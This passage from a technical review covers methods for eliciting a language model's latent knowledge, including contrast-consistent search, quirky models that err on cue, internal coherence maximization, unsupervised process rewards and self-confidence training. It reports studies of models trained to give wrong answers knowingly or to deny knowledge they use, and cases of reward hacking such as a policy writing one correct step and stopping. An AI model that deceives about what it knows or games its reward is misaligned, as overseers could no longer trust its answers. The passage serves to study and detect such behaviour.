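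Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA also gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Once researchers have built and normalised the contrast pairs, standard methods seem to find nearly everything that CCS finds.

This does not mean that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA rewards something similar. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalisation makes each average zero, so the variance of the difference is

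Var(X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term makes the variance larger when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. In the earlier example, the scores in each pair were 1 and −1, so the difference was always 2 or −2 and its variance was 4. If both texts in each pair had the same score, the variance would be 0.

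The formula also shows why the method can find an irrelevant feature instead of truth. PCA chooses the direction with the most variance, whatever that direction represents. Schouten and Bloem (2025) bring the two methods closer together by rewriting CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix problem that can be solved directly, without repeated training steps. Their versions perform about as well as CCS and are simpler and more predictable, but features other than truth can still be consistent.

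### Removing distractions with clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair, which cancels most of what differs, including truth, but keeps what the texts share, such as the word "Banana". They then used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and normalised each group separately. Among the "Banana" pairs, the word affects every "positive" text in much the same way, so subtracting the group's average removes the effect.

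The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B. The last column gives the result for a probe trained with labels.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

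These are large gains for CCS, but PCA barely improved when the distraction was Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On three models, they could not reproduce the result in which her opinion was only implied.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS became more accurate when the prompt described a careful Professor Smith who never fell for common myths, a problem that cluster normalisation did not fix. When Laurito and colleagues tested this on statements chosen to include misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt, and cluster normalisation barely changed either score. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was available in both cases, but the professor prompt seems to have made it easier for CCS to find.

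The method would probably not remove a human simulator either. Like a feature for truth, a feature for "a person would believe this" is active for one text in a pair and inactive for the other. Averaging the pair cancels this feature, so the clusters cannot separate it out.

### Models trained to err on cue

To test whether probes can recover knowledge that a model does not state, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight base models on twelve datasets (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 21 + 34 = 65 true and 21 + 34 = 55 false.

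The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the true answer always matches what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two don't always match. In the hardest test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels averaged 0.53 on the hard questions, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions averaged 0.87. The best transferred probe, an ordinary supervised one applied to contrast pairs, reached 0.79. The table shows how much of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87 each method recovered.

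| Method | Trained on | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |
| PCA | All questions | 36% |

The best probe recovered 89% of the corresponding gap when the questions were no harder than those used in training. These results are good evidence that a model can encode the truth while outputting something else, and that a simple probe can often extract it.

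In the last two rows, including questions that nobody can label made the unsupervised methods much worse, even though being able to use such questions is supposed to be their advantage. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. With ten or more differently worded templates for each dataset, the share it recovered from Mistral 7B fell from 67% to below zero, while the best supervised probe's share fell only from 87% to 83%.

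CCS and PCA rarely learned to predict the model's statements instead of the truth, whereas supervised probes sometimes did in the later layers of a network. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe performs nearly as well as at its best layer. They also built a detector that learns how the probes normally behave on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of untruthful answers. Such a detector could warn people not to trust the model's stated answer, though it cannot supply the right one.

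The experiment tests for only one of the failures that worried ARC. It shows that most probes did more than predict the model's output. But Alice is right on both easy and hard questions, so a probe that learned "what Alice would say" would get the same score as one that learned the truth. Detecting a human simulator would require a character who, like a human rater, is right on easy questions and wrong on some hard ones. The fine-tuning also taught the models Alice's correct answers, which may have made the truth easier to find than in an ordinary model.

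### Truth directions and newer methods

With labels, researchers can look for a truth direction much more simply, by taking the difference between the average activations of true statements and those of false statements. They score a new statement by its position along this direction. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), work by Marks and Tegmark on the geometry of truth showed that language models represent truth and falsehood linearly, so a single direction can separate them. In the tests on quirky models, this method recovered 69% of the gap without using contrast pairs, about the same as a standard supervised probe at 68%. Changing activations along this direction also affected the models' answers much more than changing them along the standard probe's direction, which suggests that the models use it.

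Transfer was uneven, however: the best supervised probe recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment but only 40% on SciQ, a set of science questions. ARC's objection also applies to truth directions, because the labels come from people. If the human labels are right for every training statement, training a probe on "true" and training it on "what an informed person would believe" may give the same direction.

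Recent work has moved beyond single directions. *MechELK* (2026) first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, to find where a model stores an answer. It then intervenes on the activations to test whether those features affect the model's output, and changes the activations so that the model gives the stored answer. The method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Researchers need the right answer to know that the model's is wrong, so this figure does not show how well the method would work on questions that nobody can answer.

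*Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on its latent states. Other researchers have trained separate models to read activations and describe them in words. A persona that can reason about what it finds might answer questions that do not fit a yes-or-no probe, but it needs training examples that come with answers.

Recovering some hidden knowledge may not require access to a model's activations. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Both interpretability tools and methods that used only the model's text recovered the word. In a larger test, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that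 they knew it. One family wrote replies that assumed the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then measured how well each technique helped another model guess the secret. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue it.

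## Can a model label its own training data?

Researchers can use what a model knows without reading its activations by having it label a dataset and then training it on those labels. The risk is that the labels will repeat the model's mistakes. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to avoid this by choosing all the labels together, so that each one fits the rest. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts from a base model and needs no human labels. On two benchmarks, it performed almost as well as training on correct labels, but much simpler methods turned out to do nearly as well.

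### Scoring a set of labels

ICM works on claims that are either true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It gives a whole set of labels a score with two parts, and the main one is mutual predictability. For each claim, the base model sees all the other claims with their labels, and ICM records how probable the model finds the label in question. The logarithms of these probabilities are then added up:

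P(D) = sum over all examples of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can infer from the examples.

The rule may be a trivial one, however. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will expect the next one to be "True" as well, whatever the claim. The second part of the score, I(D), therefore counts logical contradictions. Two claims that A is better than B and that B is better than A can't both be true, and neither can two solutions to a maths problem with different final answers. The full score is

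U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

and Wen and colleagues usually start with α at 50.

They illustrate the idea with four statements about lying and about hacking tests, which means writing code that passes its tests without doing the job. A similar example, with invented wording and probabilities, uses the statements "Lying to users is fine", "Lying to users is wrong", "Hacking tests is fine" and "Hacking tests is wrong".

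| Labels, in that order | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels that mark lying as wrong but hacking tests as acceptable are consistent. They score badly because people who condemn one kind of cheating usually condemn the other, so the model assigns each label a low probability. Marking both as acceptable is also consistent, and it scores lower than marking both as wrong only because the model assigns it a lower probability.

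Labelling everything true gets the best score, even though it produces two contradictions by the formula's count, which includes each contradiction in both directions. With α at 50, a small gain in predictability outweighs the penalty. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them as it runs.

### The search

Four statements have only 16 possible sets of labels, but 2,560 have far too many to try. ICM therefore searches with a form of simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck.

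The search begins with random labels for a few examples, usually eight. Starting with random labels for the whole dataset often trapped the search in a poor solution, and starting with none gave the model too little information about the task. At each step, ICM picks an example, strongly favouring unlabelled ones logically linked to those already labelled, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score. ICM decides whether to accept the change only after resolving any contradiction, so a correct label can overturn earlier mistakes.

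ICM always accepts a change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score by d, ICM accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T is 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n) at step n. ICM therefore has a 61% chance of accepting a drop of 5 at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. The search can also return to an example and relabel it, which helps it recover from a bad start. In one test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when every initial label was wrong.

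### Results on the benchmarks

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples from each of three benchmarks, then trained base versions of Llama 3.1 on the labels. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the task was to judge whether a given solution was correct. For TruthfulQA, it was to judge whether an answer was correct, and for Alpaca, which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. The table shows accuracy on new examples. "Golden" labels are the benchmark's own correct labels, and the figures for the untrained model are approximate.

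| Benchmark | Untrained model | CCS | ICM | Golden labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% | |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% | |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | | 65.5% |

ICM beat contrast-consistent search (CCS), a label-free probe, by at least ten points on every benchmark, even though the CCS figures are for its best layer. ICM's win over human labels on Alpaca is less impressive than it looks, because the labels it beat were noisy rather than careful. Each human training label came from a single person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four.

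Another experiment tested a task at which models are much better than people. The model had to choose which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be by the man. Five hired annotators got 60% right on the test set, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as with golden labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did worse, presumably because only 53.8% of them were correct.

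Wen and colleagues were suspicious of such good results, so they repeated the experiments with a copy of the data that contained no labels. One of them also replicated the findings on another model with separate code. They considered whether Llama had seen the benchmarks in pretraining, but thought this less likely because the model did little better than chance without further training. This is weak evidence, because ICM is meant to draw out knowledge that a model does not show when simply asked.

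Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM has limits. The concept must be salient, meaning the model readily picks it out without labels, so ICM can't discover a private taste for poems about the sun. The prompt must also have room for many examples, which rules out long texts.

### Training a reward model without human labels

Conversations with a commercial chatbot can run to thousands of tokens each, so a prompt can't hold many of them. For such data, Wen and colleagues describe a version of ICM that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. The model first labels every example by itself. The researchers then split the data into parts, called folds, keeping logically linked examples together. For each fold, they train a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds and use it to relabel that fold. Where linked labels conflict, they keep the one the model is most confident about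 and change the others to agree with it. They then merge the folds and repeat the process.

With 5,000 preference pairs and ten folds, each round needs ten copies of the model, each trained on about 4,500 pairs. Leaving out one pair at a time, as in the original definition of mutual predictability, would need 5,000 copies. But the scalable version never calculates the score U(D) or rejects a label, so it has no annealing search, only repeated self-training with a consistency check.

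In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues reported using ICM to label 6,000 preference pairs from the data behind Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 pairs, and trained the final reward model on the whole set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on the human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the other, as judged by the reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both assistants were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had far more training and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one.

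The second version makes more cautious claims. It compares reward models built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, using 512 or 5,000 preference pairs. With 5,000 pairs, ICM averaged 69% on RewardBench for Haiku and 79% for Sonnet. This was 15.2 points higher than training on 512 human labels for Haiku and 6 points higher for Sonnet, which makes ICM useful when human labels are scarce. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM scored slightly higher with Haiku but lower with Sonnet.

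Much of the difference for Sonnet came from two hard parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics. Most of the reward models scored close to chance on these parts, but Sonnet reached 66% with 5,000 human labels. A Claude 4 Sonnet assistant trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, but was weaker on maths and code. The stronger model apparently learned something from the human labels that ICM could not elicit from it.

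All of these experiments still use a reward model, so reward hacking remains possible. ICM replaces only the people who label preference pairs. People still write the question, which in the first experiment was "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?", and decide what counts as a contradiction. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's blog, that the method gives limited control over the resulting model and still needs a task description or a constitution. They suggest combining it with constitutional AI by having ICM label which of two responses follows a written principle more closely.

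### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In a January 2026 follow-up, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of ICM mattered. For each method, they measured how much it closed the gap between an untrained model and one given golden labels.

The simplest method was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within one point of its score with golden labels. Even examples with wrong labels show a base model what the task is about and what form the answer should take. Random labels helped less on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for golden labels.

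Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap. The model first labels some examples without help. Eight of those examples, half labelled true and half false, go into a prompt that the model uses to label a new batch, and 128 examples from that batch go into the final prompt. Between rounds, Shrivastava and colleagues enforced consistency by keeping the model's most confident answer to each question and changing any labels that contradicted it. The table shows the share of the gap recovered across the benchmarks, both when the labels went into a prompt and when the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on them.

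| Method | In a prompt | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Bootstrapping also takes much less computation. Each time ICM considers a new label, it must recompute the probability of every label already in the set, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples takes at least 33,000 passes through the model, which took hours with Llama 3.1 70B on four H200 chips. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. For this reason, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use bootstrapping instead of ICM in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and find that bootstrapping becomes unreliable on harder test sets.

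Part of the gap that ICM closed may have come from a flaw in the prompts. The prompts in the published code ended with a space, which is unusual in Llama's training text unless a number follows. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly with no examples and more with randomly labelled ones. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy for the untrained model and 78% with golden labels, which leaves only three points for any method to recover. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the untrained model, and the reason for the discrepancy isn't certain.

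The near-tie with golden labels also depends on having little data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the GSM8K and Alpaca training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, accuracy with golden labels rose by about ten points. The unsupervised methods mostly failed to improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. They did not run ICM itself at this scale. Their explanation is that a small training run mainly draws out what a model already knows, while a larger one can teach it something new. This fits the results for Claude 4 Sonnet, where 5,000 human labels did better than ICM.

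### Leaked answers and failed reproductions

A more specific problem with the TruthfulQA result is that its consistency rule, as Shrivastava and colleagues describe it, can't be applied without the golden labels. They report that two answers had to get the same label if their golden labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. In Anthropic's summary, the rule instead forbids two different answers to one question from both being correct.

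For example, one question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label, so the rule allows only two options, all true or all false. A model that has learned that London is the seat of the British government can reject all four, even if it has learned nothing about the others. The four answers also contradict each other, which makes "all true" improbable under the model and may push the search towards the right labels.

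Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole result. Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule lowered TruthfulQA results only moderately, whereas on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim. But the 90.9% doesn't cleanly measure what the model could do without any labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code, although ICM's authors confirmed that the settings were right. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding the peak requires correct labels, and methods like ICM are meant for tasks where nobody has them.

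### Does mutual predictability matter?

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. To support this, they tested whether it matters which labels are wrong, as well as how many. They randomly flipped some golden labels until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's, and models prompted with ICM's labels still did substantially better. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran a similar test on opinion surveys in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, and ICM's labels gave an advantage of about eight points over equally accurate but less coherent ones.

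A wrong label that fits the model's own view of a subject therefore does less harm than a random error. But bootstrapping should have the same advantage, because the model uses earlier labels to choose each new one, which may raise mutual predictability without measuring it. The tests support using coherent labels, but they don't show that ICM's compute-intensive search is necessary. In another comparison by Shrivastava and colleagues, a probe trained with an objective modelled on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS.

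*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that covers both methods. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, with each answer conditioned on the ones before it. ICM conditions each answer on all the others, and simple bootstrapping approximately samples sets of answers in proportion to their probability.

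In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on chips, each at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, although mayonnaise is not the most popular choice for either food.

Qiu and colleagues prove that favouring coherent answers gives a guarantee about accuracy in bad cases, and that this guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are closest to the distribution that produced the correct answers. A pretrained model is the natural candidate for supplying these probabilities because it has learned from so much text. They note that the strongest guarantee may not give the best results in practice, and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of favouring simple answers.

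The theory also suggests that such methods share a weakness of CCS, because common misconceptions can be as consistent with one another as true claims are. Shrivastava and colleagues give a similar reason for doubting that simple elicitation will draw out superhuman knowledge from very capable models.

Still, coherence between answers can help distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones when each answer's own probability does not. In a small experiment, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems, and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher log-probabilities, so an endogenous reward based only on log-probability would have favoured them. But when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher.

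They also found signs of over-optimisation. A model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answer to each of 100 maths problems, using its answers to the others as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but the average run had peaked at 45.9% about halfway through. Choosing the best round after the fact exaggerates the peak, but the decline resembles the one Shrivastava and colleagues saw with ICM.

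ICM also needs a capable enough base model. Wen and colleagues found that it did somewhat worse than golden labels on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, but not with the 70B model. OLMo-3-7B, the weakest of six models that Mahbub and colleagues tested, did worse with ICM's examples than with no examples on three of four datasets. Later papers apply ICM beyond factual questions; *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, for example, applies it to moral judgements.

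### Finding the first wrong step

Most reward models score a whole response, but a process reward model scores each reasoning step. Training one usually requires step labels from people, or at least a set of correct final answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses neither and instead takes the labels from a language model's token probabilities.

The model reads a solution with a plus sign after each correct step and a minus sign after the first wrong one. To test whether the first mistake is in step 3, for example, the researchers put plus signs after steps 1 and 2 and a minus sign after step 3, then add up the log-probabilities of the three signs. Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.8 after step 2 and 0.3 after step 3:

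| First wrong step | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | log 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | log 0.9 + log 0.2 | −1.71 |
| Step 3 | log 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.7 | −0.69 |
| None | log 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.3 | −1.53 |

Step 3 is the most plausible place for the mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together in one long prompt, so the earlier solutions and their proposed labels serve as examples for the later ones. As with ICM, this can reward giving every solution the same label. They therefore weight each label by the length of its solution, and add a penalty when more than three quarters of the weighted labels in a batch are "first step" or "no mistake".

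Gadetsky and colleagues then use reinforcement learning to train a process reward model that proposes labels with high joint scores. Once trained, it reads each solution separately. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake, it scored 58.3 on GSM8K, compared with 49.8 for the original model judging each solution alone. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it scored 39.8 compared with 26.6. These scores combine accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the best supervised models may still be better at this task.

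When the unsupervised model was used to choose the best of eight solutions to each problem, average accuracy was 60.1%. It was 60.0% with an otherwise similar model trained on human step labels, and 60.8% with the best of the other supervised models. These differences are too small to show much about which reward model is better.

In reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged about 47% across three maths benchmarks after training on the unsupervised reward, compared with 43% after training on a check of the final answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the supervised process reward collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, while training on the unsupervised reward ran to the end without visible reward hacking.

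The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked the unsupervised reward too, by writing one correct opening step and stopping, which earned a reward of up to 0.99. With the supervised reward, the same model learned much sooner to write almost nothing. To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train another reward model on the unsupervised model's labels. With this reward model, the policy put its entire solution into a single step instead of writing almost nothing. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend mainly on the labels, not on how the reward model learns from them.

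Both process reward models started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Gadetsky and colleagues stress that its post-training included no labels for individual reasoning steps, but the experiment doesn't show what a base model could do.

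## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence?

A model can also learn from its own judgements without first turning them into labels. Developers measure how confident the model is in each of its responses and use reinforcement learning to make high-confidence responses more likely. On mathematics problems, this can raise a model's score about as much as rewarding correct answers does. But the gains vary a lot between models, and longer training often destroys them.

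### Four measures of confidence

The simplest measure is the log-probability of the whole response, log π(y | x). The endogenous reward ranks responses to the same prompt in the same way. Two other measures use the probabilities of every possible next token, including those the model did not choose. The entropy at one position is

−(sum over all tokens v of p(v) log p(v))

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely, so the reward is the negative of the entropy, added up or averaged over the response.

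Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, instead use self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal for every token. Their method, Intuitor, uses it as the only reward. For a vocabulary of N tokens, self-certainty at one position is

−(1/N) × (sum over all tokens v of log(N × p(v)))

and the reward is the average over the response. The table shows all three measures at one position for a vocabulary of four tokens.

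| Next-token probabilities | Log-probability of the first token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.36 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so it mostly reflects the few likely tokens. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so with a real vocabulary it mostly reflects how little probability the model gives to the many thousands of tokens that don't fit.

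The fourth measure is agreement between the model's own answers. The model solves a problem several times, and a solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. If five of eight solutions end in 12 and three in 15, the five earn the reward, even if the correct answer is 15. *TTRL* (2025) uses this reward to train models on test questions without their answers, and reports that the trained model can become more accurate than the majority vote that supplied its rewards. Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most code. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* partly avoids this limit by grouping responses with the same meaning and rewarding each according to the size of its group.

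### How much do scores improve?

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, using 35,000 problems and four responses to each. GRPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms that compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

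| Reward | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 |
| Agreement with the model's other answers | 40.7 |
| Response log-probability | 41.6 |
| Low entropy | 42.9 |
| Correct answers, GRPO | 42.1 |
| Correct answers, RLOO | 43.9 |

The rewards that used no labels worked almost as well as those based on correct answers. But Agarwal and colleagues chose when to stop each run by testing the model on a validation set. If that test measured accuracy, they still needed some correct answers.

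Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with seven solutions to each. They also tested it on the code benchmarks LiveCodeBench (writing programs) and CRUXEval (predicting a program's output).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
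| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty gave slightly worse results on mathematics than rewarding correct answers, but much better results on code, which the model had not trained on. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar advantage on LiveCodeBench, scoring 9.9% with self-certainty and 5.6% with correct answers, but larger models did not. The two rewards gave scores within about a point of each other with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and both gave only 2.8% with OLMo 2 7B.

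Much of the improvement in the weakest models probably comes from learning to answer in a usable form. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B often responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it solved 0.2% of GSM8K problems. After training, it solved 71.1%. It is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from one pass through 7,500 problems without answers.

Most of these experiments use the model's confidence in place of a check of the final answer, so they provide less evidence about whether it can replace a model of human preferences. The closest evidence is from AlpacaEval, where self-certainty training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 4.5% to 12.8%, while training on correct answers raised it to 8.5%. Neither training run used preference labels, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare them with ordinary RLHF.

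### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve without new information. It defines sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the responses in which it is most confident. A model can quickly compute the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can require searching an enormous number of possibilities. Training does some of that search in advance.

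For response log-probability, the effect follows from the solution to the RLHF objective given earlier, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β). If the reward is α log π_ref, then e^(r/β) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, and so

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, then 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. This improves the model if the first answer is right, but lowers its accuracy from 40% to 31% if the second is. Repeating the process with the new model as both the reward and the reference raises the favoured answer's probability to 0.84, and a third round raises it to 0.96.

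Sharpening can also favour the wrong answer even when the model gives the right one more often, because it acts on the probability of each exact response. In the earlier example, the correct definition had six wordings with a probability of 0.1 each, and the mistaken one had two with a probability of 0.2 each. Squaring these probabilities lowers the share of correct responses from 60% to 43%. A majority vote would count the six correct wordings together and reward them.

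Sharpening therefore helps only if the model tends to be more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues found that this is often the case. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions to MATH problems than to its incorrect ones. Across six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step.

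Agarwal and colleagues got weaker results when they changed the model or the task. Low-entropy training raised the average maths score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 19.6 to 19.9, while training on correct answers raised it to 25.6. They also tested whether a Qwen model could predict a person's values from that person's earlier statements. Its accuracy was 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% afterwards. Raising a model's confidence seems to help little if the model has not learned what a particular person would prefer.

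### What does Theorem 2 prove?

Li and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee for the endogenous reward. Their second theorem compares a base model with the policy that maximises this reward, and asks how much less true reward each would earn than the expert who wrote the training text. Imitating the expert token by token can let errors build up, since one mistake leads to unfamiliar text in which further mistakes are more likely. With H as the number of tokens and ε as the largest difference between the model's and the expert's log-probabilities for any token, the proof gives these limits:

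| Policy | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.71 × H × (H + 1) × ε |
| After reinforcement learning | 2 × α × H × ε |

The upper limit on the base model's shortfall grows with the square of the length, while the upper limit on the trained policy's shortfall grows in proportion to the length. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning provably improves on the base model, but comparing two upper limits doesn't prove this. For 500 tokens, with α at 1 and ε at 0.01, the limits are about 1,771 and 10. If the base model fell short by 3 and the trained policy by 8, both limits would hold even though training had made the model worse. Proving an improvement would require, for example, a lower limit above 10 on the base model's shortfall.

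The limits are also loose. Li and colleagues assume that each token's true reward is between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 500 on a response of 500 tokens. The first limit is far above 500, and the second exceeds 500 once ε is above 0.5. A single rare token can raise ε above 0.5, as in the earlier example where the model gave a token twice the expert's probability.

Another problem is that the proof uses the expert's own log-probabilities as the "true reward", apart from terms that cancel between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the expert gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. With α at 1, the expert's average reward is −0.67, while a policy that always gives the more common answer gets −0.51. The policy therefore counts as better than the expert, even if the common answer is a misconception.

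The theorem also depends on leaving out the entropy term. The derivation of the endogenous reward assumed an expert who maximises reward plus α times entropy. If the new policy π has the same objective and its reward comes from the base model π_base, it should maximise

average of (α log π_base(y | x) − α log π(y | x)) = −α × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The equation omits the term for the prompt because it is the same for every policy. The right-hand side is at most zero, and equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore the original model, so training should change nothing.

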